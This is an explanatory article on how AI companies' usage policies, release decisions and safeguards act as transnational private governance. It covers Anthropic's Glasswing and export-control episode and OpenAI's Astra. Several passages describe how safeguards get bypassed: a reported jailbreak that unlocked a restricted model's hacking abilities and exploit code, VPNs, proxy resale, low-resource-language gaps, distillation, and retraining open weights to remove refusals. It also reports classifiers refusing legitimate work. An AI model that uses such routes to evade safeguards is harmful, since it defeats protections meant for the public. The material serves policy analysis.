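# Transnational private governance and the global reach of company AI policies

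## What transnational private governance is

Transnational private governance consists of rules that mainly non-state bodies make and enforce, and that apply in several countries at once. The rules of artificial intelligence companies are a recent case. A national AI law binds people and firms within that country's jurisdiction, and another country that wants the same rule has to pass its own law or sign a treaty. But if a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers decides that the chatbot will no longer write political advertisements, the change can reach users in Brazil, Kenya and Japan on the same day, without a vote in any of their legislatures.

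AI services cross borders easily, which also weakens national law. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, argued that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even inside the state that passes it, because people can use AI products from abroad and suffer from accidents and misuse that begin abroad. They described four kinds of international institution that might fill the gap. Company rules can take effect without such an institution or any agreement between governments.

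### Three kinds of company rule

A *usage policy* sets out who may use a company's models and for what. It might forbid help with weapons or fraud, or refuse accounts to children, and customers must accept it to use the service. A *release decision* is the company's choice of whether, when, to whom and in what form to make a model available. The company can open the model to the public, restrict it to selected customers, or keep it in-house. A *safety framework* is a published document in which a developer explains how it assesses severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds, such as a given level of skill at breaking into computer systems.

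These rules affect different people. Usage policies bind customers. Safety frameworks contain a company's promises about its own conduct, and outsiders have to judge whether it keeps them. Release decisions impose no obligations, but they determine what everyone else can obtain.

How much of this a company can enforce depends on where the model runs. A *hosted model* runs on servers that the developer or its partners control, so the company can monitor use, refuse a request or close an account. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights (the numerical parameters it acquires in training) anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The developer may attach a licence, but it cannot see what people do with their copies or take them back, so after release it can no longer enforce its policies by technical means.

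### Treaties, official networks, contracts and self-regulation

Political scientists developed the concept by studying other industries, especially their environmental and labour rules. Hale (2019), in *Transnational Actors and Transnational Governance in Global Environmental Politics*, adopts a definition by the political scientists Roger and Dauvergne, which requires non-state actors to adopt rules that aim to steer behaviour toward a shared public goal in at least two states. Cafaggi, in *New Foundations of Transnational Private Regulation*, adds that private rule-makers may use their own power or power that international law or national legislation gives them.

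Unlike transnational private governance, treaties are made by states and normally reach companies indirectly, through each government's regulation of the firms on its own territory. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, therefore leave treaties off their map of the field and include only schemes that address firms directly. A scheme can address firms directly without being private, however. The OECD, an organisation of states, has addressed companies directly since 1976 through its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises.

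Government networks are harder to distinguish from private governance because they also work informally and without a treaty, but their rule-makers are all public servants. In the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, for example, officials from national regulators agree on standards for banks, and governments then write those standards into their own law. Scholars disagree about how broad the related term "transnational governance" should be. Bulkeley, Andonova and colleagues, in *Governing climate change transnationally*, include alliances of cities and regions, because they require only that a scheme cross a border and have at least one participant other than a national government. The narrower term "transnational private governance" excludes such alliances.

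A usage policy is usually a contract in legal form, but some of its clauses are also governance. In an ordinary contract, two parties settle the terms of an exchange that concerns the two of them. A large AI company offers the same terms to all its customers, few of whom can negotiate, and some of the clauses protect people who never signed anything, such as the targets of a fraud. A clause about late payment is purely commercial, but a clause against using the model to write scam messages has a public purpose, even if the company also adopted it to protect its reputation. Bulkeley and colleagues similarly favour a reading on which a scheme is public because it acts on a matter of public concern, whoever runs it and whatever their interests.

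Transnational private governance differs from domestic self-regulation, in which the firms of one country agree on rules for themselves, only in that it crosses borders. This limits what the state can do. At home, a government can reward volunteers or threaten other firms with legislation. In 2000, for example, the United States Environmental Protection Agency began offering fewer inspections and quicker permits to firms that committed to better environmental performance. No government has that power over a scheme that spans forty countries. Abbott and Snidal call the result an "orchestration deficit", in which private schemes have to win acceptance on their own from companies, buyers, investors and campaigners, under pressures that are weaker and less certain than state action. They add that no scheme is wholly private, since every participant is a legal entity under some state's law.

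### Who makes the rules, and on whose authority

Abbott and Snidal sort the schemes using what they call the governance triangle. Its corners stand for states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and they place each scheme nearer to a corner the larger that group's share in running it. The NGO corner also includes trade unions, student groups, socially minded investors and every other private actor except the firms that the rules target. They divide the triangle into seven zones according to which groups dominate.

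| Who governs the scheme | Examples from Abbott and Snidal, with starting year |
|---|---|
| States | OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises (1976); Germany's Blue Angel eco-label (1978) |
| Firms | The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme (1987); Gap's labour code (1992) |
| NGOs | Sullivan Principles on business conduct (1977); Rugmark label against child labour in carpet-making (1994) |
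| States and firms | ISO 14001 standard for environmental management (1996); UN Global Compact (2000) |
| States and NGOs | Principles for Responsible Investment (2006) |
| Firms and NGOs | Forest Stewardship Council (1993); Fair Labor Association (1999) |
| All three | Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights (2000); Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds (2003) |

The positions are approximate, as Abbott and Snidal warn, because a group may lead in writing a rule but play little part in enforcing it. Firms acting alone account for hundreds of schemes, perhaps thousands, while the zone that states share with NGOs is almost empty. Before 1985, states and their organisations made nearly all the labour, environmental and human-rights rules. Codes written by NGOs and by firms multiplied from the mid-1980s, and by the late 1990s the public expected any large multinational to have one.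 Joint schemes came later.

Abbott, Green and Keohane, in *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance*, attribute part of this growth to lower barriers to entry. A new intergovernmental organisation is difficult to create and has to find room among many existing ones, whereas a few NGOs or companies can found a private standard-setter cheaply and change its course quickly. Bulkeley and colleagues assembled a database of sixty transnational climate initiatives, some private and some partly or wholly public, and only a tenth of them dated from before 1997.

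*The platform governance triangle* (Gorwa, 2019) uses the triangle to map informal arrangements in Europe over what users may post on services such as Facebook and Google. The triangle also fits AI companies. A usage policy that one developer writes for its own models belongs at the firms' corner, and safety commitments that several developers make at a government's invitation would lie on the side between firms and states.

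The triangle shows who runs a scheme but not where their right to make rules comes from. *Rethinking Private Authority* (Green 2014) distinguishes two sources of that right. Under delegated authority, states hand a task to private actors, who govern on their behalf. Under what Green calls entrepreneurial authority, private actors write rules unasked and then get others to adopt them through persuasion, pressure or material benefits. "Self-claimed" is a plainer term, although for Green these actors have no authority until others adopt their rules.

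Green's two main examples, in a summary of the book for The Regulatory Review, both come from climate policy. The states in the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, agreed to create a market in carbon offsets and delegated the checking of offset projects to private auditors, supervised by the treaty's secretariat. The same states could not agree on emissions trading more broadly. In the absence of an agreement, two NGOs developed the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method companies use to count their own emissions, and it became the leading standard without any government commissioning it. Green concludes from such cases that delegation tends to occur when powerful states agree and a strong international body can supervise the agents, while self-claimed authority is more likely where powerful states disagree and such a body is weak or missing. Green's random sample of 152 environmental treaties from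 1902 to 2002 also suggests that states have long delegated to private agents, steadily but sparingly, and kept them under control. Most self-claimed rule-making dates from the two decades before the book.

The rules that AI companies write for their own products rest mostly on self-claimed authority, since no state commissioned them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a delegated version, in which governments would set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy the services of one of these regulators. A regulator could hold licences in many countries at once. Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer, so the proposal comes in part from the industry it would regulate. Its stated purpose, however, is to leave choices about values with accountable governments and only the technical methods with private firms.

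### Whether one company's policy counts

If only one developer forbids the use of its models for political advertising, the literature can support calling that ban either governance or merely a house rule.

There is precedent for treating a single company's rules as governance. Abbott and Snidal include the codes of single companies on their triangle, among them Gap's labour rules and a fair-trade initiative of The Body Shop, the cosmetics retailer. Green calls Walmart a global rule-maker because it has written sustainability standards for more than two hundred products, and its suppliers must meet them or lose its business. Bulkeley and colleagues offer three tests, none of which depends on the number of rule-makers: governance pursues a public goal, steers a group of people, and has authority that the group recognises, with or without a formal mandate. The advertising ban meets the first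 two tests, but its authority is doubtful. Users of a hosted model may comply only because the server refuses the request, which is hard to call recognition. Green's criteria are easier to meet because they include pressure as one way a rule wins adoption, and Walmart's suppliers have little more choice than the chatbot's users.

One can object that the word applies only to a rule that several firms share. A company can change its own policy without consulting anyone, and its rivals can sell what it refuses to sell. On this view the ban is a decision about a product, like a bookshop's decision not to stock a certain title, and it does not govern political advertising. Scholarly usage gives the view some support. Roger and Dauvergne's definition refers to non-state actors in the plural and to a shared goal, and Gomes and Rojas Merchán (2017), in *Transnational Governance*, found that most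 of the twenty most influential papers on the subject stress the multiplicity of the actors involved. That finding is weak evidence, since a field can contain many kinds of actor while some of its schemes have only one author. Abbott and Snidal's remark that some companies adopted largely symbolic codes to avert regulation, and that critics exposed several as shams, is stronger evidence against counting a single firm's policy as governance.

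The first answer, which counts single-firm codes, fits the concept better. Those codes occupy one of the busiest zones of the triangle, and a definition that excluded them would leave out Walmart, whose standards affect production at thousands of suppliers. But the objection does identify a limit, because one company's policy governs only that company's users. A rule could govern the activity itself only if competing suppliers also followed it.

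The limit matters because of the kind of problem that safety rules address. Abbott and Snidal distinguish coordination problems from prisoner's dilemmas. In a coordination problem, such as manufacturers settling on a common plug, each firm gains by doing what the others do, so the reason to join grows with every new member. Regulation deals with prisoner's dilemmas, in which each firm does better by breaking the rule whatever the others do, but breaking it harms the public. The reason to join therefore does not grow with membership. An AI developer that turns away a paying customer on safety grounds faces this second kind of problem, because it loses the revenue and a developer without the rule may pick it up.

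The effect of AI companies' worldwide rules therefore depends on two questions. The first is which users, countries and kinds of model the rules cover, and what a government can do to stop or extend that reach. The second is whether that reach matters if some developers don't adopt such rules. Both questions arose long before chatbots, with forest certification, ISO standards and the rules of card-payment networks.

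## How a company's AI rules take effect worldwide, and where they do not

A company can enforce its rules for a hosted model worldwide, without help from a court or regulator in the user's country, because every request reaches servers where it can apply them. It can also treat users differently, since it knows which account sent a request and can estimate where the request came from.

### How a company enforces rules on a hosted model

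A company starts enforcing its AI rules during training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on examples of good responses, including refusals of requests it should decline. The model's weights then store the tendency to refuse. Users in many countries get answers from the same weights, so this tendency applies to all of them without any check on where they live.

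OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested this layer of trained refusals in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of cybersecurity "jailbreak" tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and by its own figures about one request in twelve still got past Astra's trained refusals.

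Companies also apply their AI rules through contracts. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, a business that signs up agrees to the company's usage policies. A customer can accept such a contract from almost anywhere, and no legislature has to act. The company that customers contract with varies. Business customers in the European Economic Area or Switzerland contract with an Irish company, while OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) bind most individual users to a company in Delaware and include provisions for arbitrating disputes. Anthropic similarly makes access to its Claude models conditional on its usage policy and its list of supported countries. These contracts have practical force because the companies can cut off service to violators rather than sue each one abroad.

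While the model is running, separate programs called classifiers score requests and answers and can block them. Some of OpenAI's classifiers read the model's internal activity, and its monitoring of high-risk users looks at more context than a single exchange. The company also sets a stricter boundary for accounts it considers risky, so two users in the same city may get different answers to the same question while two users on different continents get the same answer. Mistakes also affect users across borders. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule.

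Staff and automated systems also review accounts, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes using both. Anthropic's Safeguards Team can warn users, slow or limit their access, and suspend or close their accounts. The company forbids banned users from returning through a different account. Users who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal to the company itself. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also commit it to reporting apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation, with no exception for users in other countries.

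Many people use a model through a cloud provider or another company's product and never deal with its developer. Anthropic applies its policy to these users too. The software firm Knack (2026), for example, lists the usage policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI among the terms for its AI app builder, so a small business that uses the tool has to follow both developers' rules. The data company Databricks reproduces an earlier version of OpenAI's policy, *Usage policies* (2025), in its own documentation.

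Some of these duties protect people who have no contract with anyone in the chain. If a lender uses Claude to recommend whether to approve a loan, Anthropic requires the lender to have a qualified person review the recommendation and to tell the applicant that AI played a part. Similar duties cover hiring, housing and medical advice. The lender's duties apply even if the law in the applicant's country gives no such rights, but the applicant probably has no way to enforce them if the lender ignores them.

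Each intermediary makes misuse harder for the developer to see. OpenAI's current policy addresses this by requiring platforms to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which loosens safeguards for approved security professionals, addresses it by requiring customers who use Claude through Google's Agent Platform to turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

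### One rule for every country

The simplest pattern is a single text for all users. OpenAI's current policy has an effective date of 20 November 2026. Anthropic's has an effective date of 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is dated 17 December 2024 and covers the Google products that refer to it.

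| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | No political campaigning, lobbying or election interference | No deceptive political content, disguised mass calls to voters or voter suppression | No misleading claims about democratic processes made in order to deceive |
| Sexual content | No sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content or sexualisation of minors | No sexually explicit content | No sexually explicit content |
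| Exceptions | Case-by-case approval for specific partners | Tailored contracts for certain government customers | Possible for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where public benefits substantially outweigh harms |

These rules can be stricter than the law where the user lives. In its child safety rules, Anthropic treats everyone under eighteen as a child "regardless of jurisdiction". It also forbids using Claude for predictive policing or for deciding whom to arrest or how long a sentence should be, with no exemption for countries where these uses are legal.

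OpenAI and Anthropic each apply their rules worldwide, but the rules differ, so neither company's settle how campaigns may use AI. OpenAI bans political campaigning, and the ban covers a volunteer who asks ChatGPT to help with an honest campaign leaflet. Anthropic's election rules concern deception, fake identities and disruption, so the same leaflet would probably be acceptable on Claude.

The same policy text can prohibit different things in different countries. Both Anthropic and Google forbid uses that break applicable law, and Anthropic refers specifically to the law in the user's own jurisdiction. Anthropic also sets requirements for high-risk uses such as lending and medical advice, but it tells users to follow local law where that law conflicts with the requirements or adds to them.

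### Rules that vary by country, ownership and customer

A company can also refuse to serve a place. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, in a mid-2026 version, lists most of the world but omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anyone who uses ChatGPT from an unlisted place risks losing their account. OpenAI publishes no separate list of places excluded from its API, the interface through which developers build a model into their own software. The company does not support any country missing from the supported list.

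Such a list restricts use only if the company enforces it. China had long blocked ChatGPT, but Chinese developers could still use OpenAI's models through the API until OpenAI cut off that access in July 2024. GZERO Media reported that no government action had forced the decision, although the US government was already using export controls on chips to slow China's progress in AI.

Anthropic went further on 4 September 2025 by restricting access according to a customer's ownership as well as its location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled from places where Anthropic does not offer its products, including any that companies headquartered there own by more than 50%, directly or indirectly. The restriction applies wherever the organisation operates, so a Paris subsidiary of a Beijing company loses access to Claude even though a French-owned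 firm in the same city keeps it.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the ban. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. Companies could also use Claude's outputs to train competing models, a practice known as distillation. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, called the ban the first formal, public one of its kind by a major US AI company.

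Anthropic's ban on selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities could cost it revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", an unnamed executive with knowledge of the policy told the Financial Times, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. The executive accepted that rivals might win some of the business. This is evidence that the restriction was more than symbolic, although the estimate does not come from published accounts.

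Rules can also vary between customers in the same country. Anthropic may tailor the restrictions in its contracts with certain government customers to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI must approve any use of its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. Approved customers must still preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions such as the use of force, and may not use the tools for mass domestic surveillance. Because each company decides these cases itself, two governments that make the same request may get different answers.

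### Access for selected organisations

For its most capable models, a company may start with a list of approved users instead of a list of forbidden uses. Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April 2026, when it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security. Because the same ability would help attackers, Anthropic limited the model to defensive work by eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

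On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It would not say which countries. IDM, an Australian trade publication, relayed a Financial Times list of fourteen, most of them in Europe and none in Africa or Latin America. The list must be incomplete, since Anthropic counted more than fifteen. People elsewhere can benefit without having access, because many of the partners maintain software that organisations around the world use, and repairing a flaw in it protects all of them.

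Choosing who gets access gives the company influence over organisations that would normally be its customers or even its regulators. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that by June it had admitted more than 200 companies and governments. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in late May, but the two sides spent months negotiating the type and scope of that access, and temporary US limits on foreign access complicated the talks. By 10 September the agency was testing Mythos 5 but did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. The British government's AI institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original model, also lacked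 the newer version, according to a person familiar with the matter.

In October Anthropic replaced this case-by-case selection with a formal application process. Since 6 October 2026 its Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers:

- Defense Access, for work such as analysing malicious software, is open to individuals and organisations.
- Red Team Access, for authorised simulated attacks, is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each.
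- Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, allows up to 25 users per organisation.

Individuals prove their identity with government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply a business registration number. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access, so a foreign government takes part in reviewing any French or Indian organisation that applies. Existing members of Project Glasswing move into this tier.

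OpenAI applied staged access to some of Astra's abilities, not to the whole model. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. That level covers models that, given suitable tools and access, can discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into attacks without human direction at every stage. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, then released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme would get the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers to follow within days.

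The public version of OpenAI's Astra model can review code for security problems and repair them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explained that it refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that an attacker could use a flaw. OpenAI gave the more advanced abilities to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them through Daybreak to people doing defensive work. Two customers can therefore use the same model under different rules, depending on what OpenAI has approved for their accounts.

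Staged access gives defenders time, but Anthropic did not expect it to keep such abilities scarce for long. In June it predicted that many other AI companies would have models comparable to Mythos within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Misuse could then move to those models, however well Anthropic controls its own.

### Where enforcement weakens

Country rules depend on knowing where a user is, and users can disguise their location. A virtual private network, which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere, can make a request from an unsupported country appear to come from a supported one. OpenAI also blocks customers whose payment method comes from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Users can get around this check with a card from a supported country or an account that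 someone else has opened. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale and proxy services, including those that route other people's requests through a consumer subscription. The ban suggests that the company regards such services as a real problem, but it is not evidence of how large they are.

Ownership is harder to check than location. Anthropic introduced its 2025 rule because companies from excluded regions had kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. To enforce the rule, Anthropic has to find out who ultimately owns a customer, possibly by tracing ownership through several holding companies. Its announcement did not explain how it would do this.

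Outsiders can't easily measure how well these measures work. OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about accounts they have closed for misuse, but the companies choose which cases to describe and cannot count the accounts they failed to detect. A rise in reported bans could mean more misuse or better detection. The companies' descriptions of their safeguards are better evidence of what they try to prevent than of how often they succeed.

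Safeguards can also vary by language, even when the written rule is the same. Developers train refusals and classifiers on examples, and far more text exists in English than in languages such as Yoruba or Lao. A model may therefore refuse a request in English but answer it in a language that its safety training barely covered. An English speaker could exploit this gap with a translation tool. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for Astra is not broken down by language, so it does not show whether the protection is equally strong in every language.

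Once a model's output has left the company's servers, the company's control over it is mainly legal. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs to train competing models, or to supply the outputs to someone else who does. Its stated concern is that such training can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. OpenAI can watch for suspicious patterns while a customer is collecting outputs, but to enforce the rule afterwards it would have to find the resulting model and show where the training data came from.

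The developer of an open-weight model is in this position from the day of release. Users can remove any classifier and retrain the model to weaken its refusals, so the developer has only the licence to rely on. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers a family of downloadable medical models, prohibits using the models or "Model Derivatives" for harmful or illegal purposes, or allowing others to do so. On paper these terms apply in every country and to every modified copy, but to enforce them Google would have to learn of a violation, identify the person responsible and bring a claim that a court with jurisdiction over that person would uphold. A hospital or a large company has a reputation and assets to lose, so it has much more reason to comply than an anonymous user who has already downloaded the model.

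## How states shape, block and extend company rules

States limit AI companies' power to govern where governments cannot agree. Governments make laws that bind companies based abroad, and a company's rules work across borders only while its *home state*, where it is based, lets it offer the service and the *host states*, where people use it, do not block access.

### Laws that reach foreign companies

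Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make and enforce rules. *Territorial jurisdiction* covers people, property and conduct inside its borders. A state exercises *extraterritorial jurisdiction* when it applies its law to people or conduct abroad, as the United States does when it taxes its citizens living overseas. International law gives states more freedom to make such rules than to enforce them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad but may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission. Regulators in Brussels can therefore set rules for a company in San Francisco, but they can't send inspectors there without US permission, so enforcement depends on what the company stands to lose in Europe.

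The EU's AI Act relies on that leverage. Under Article 2, the Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to companies outside the EU if people inside it use the output of their AI systems. For example, it covers an Indian firm that uses an AI system to score loan applications for a German bank. A foreign developer normally has to appoint a representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. The European Commission can fine such a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can demand that it restrict or withdraw the model in the EU.

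The Act does not regulate how the same developer treats users in Brazil, but the developer may apply the European rule there anyway. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", in which a company adopts one market's strict rule everywhere because a single product costs less than a separate version for each market. Bradford sets five conditions. The market must be too large to abandon, its regulator must be able to enforce the rule, and the rule must be stricter than those elsewhere. The rule must also protect people, such as consumers, who will not move away to escape it, and the company must be unable to split its product cheaply by market.

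AI services meet the last condition only in part. The company behind a hosted model already treats accounts differently by country, so it can block a use in Europe and allow it elsewhere at little cost. Other duties apply once per model, so a developer that tests a model for severe risks before releasing it in Europe has also tested the model it offers in Kenya. The AI Act's rules on how companies develop models are therefore more likely to have worldwide effects than its rules on particular uses.

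### The order of 12 June 2026

A home state can impose a rule on a company whether or not the company finds it convenient. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work.

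Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the US government directing it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

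Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including Americans, though the US order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It can estimate where a request comes from, but that does not distinguish a French tourist using Fable in Chicago from an American there. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

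The government cited national security. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that officials pointed to a jailbreak, found by a trusted partner, that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. The partner was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, added that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the administration.

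Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern. When it tested the reported technique, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in getting the order lifted. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

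### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security noted that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to control shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The June letter was the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm also warned that companies that had built the models into their own software might have to block indirect access by foreign staff.

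Export law is based on the assumption that something crosses a border. Reddie observed that the weights of hosted American models typically stay on servers in the United States while people abroad use the models' capabilities. The law does cover some cases in which nothing physical moves. For example, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country.

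Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubted that a chatbot's reply fits this definition. Users see only answers, never the weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It has also held that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that users can rebuild part of a model's ability through distillation. The essay compared this to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export.

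The letter was also weak because it cited a rule about military-intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted people from every foreign country. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June.

Anthropic obeyed the order on the day it received the letter, so doubts about the order's legality did not delay its effect. A company that needs its government's goodwill may comply with an order that a court would later strike down. The government's practical power over AI companies can therefore exceed its settled legal power. In late June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

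### The European response and the terms of release

European users lost access along with everyone else. According to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was assessing the practical effects on them and that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". He also said the episode further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty. The Commission had no direct way to restore access. The AI Act sets conditions for models offered in the EU, but it does not oblige a company to offer one.

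Researchers in Europe drew different conclusions. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argued that Europe must develop and run capable models of its own, since Washington can switch off American ones at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not match models such as Mythos, and preferred to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats. Röttger's plan could work sooner. But Anthropic's contracts with its European customers did not protect them in June once the US government forbade the service, so a useful agreement would have to bind Washington as well.

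The US government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its search for security risks, to work with US authorities on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, a report from a minor outlet on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific:

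- It will give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models.
- It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers toward a voluntary industry standard for security and testing.

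Anthropic also trained a new classifier with the government's close involvement. According to the company, the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide with this classifier, so a programmer in Nairobi may have a harmless request refused because of a security concern in Washington. The US government had objected to one company's safeguards, and the company applied the remedy to all its users without any other government having to adopt the rule.

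### Which foreign regulators may test the models

The end of the export controls did not restore everyone's access to Mythos. At the end of June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over its international partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until September for Mythos 5.

BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the EU gained access to the model after five months of negotiations, and that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The European Commission attributed the access to its "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, Business Standard reported. A regulator that has to ask a company for access is in a weak position to criticise it, although a second supplier gives the agency some independence.

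The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, relies on voluntary agreements with developers, so it could not insist on seeing each new version of Mythos. In a letter published in September, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

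Later that month the dispute widened from one model to future ones. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. The quoted justification was "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

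It is unclear whether the White House also caused the first refusal. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated that a White House request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. But the exclusion became public about two weeks before the request did, and Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to Bloomberg reporting in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A company might have its own reasons to limit a new model to its home country at first, and outsiders may be unable to tell such a decision from compliance with a government request.

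On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. He had lobbied Washington for the change. The institute was already evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Narayan did not list every model, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. He was confident about future access but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

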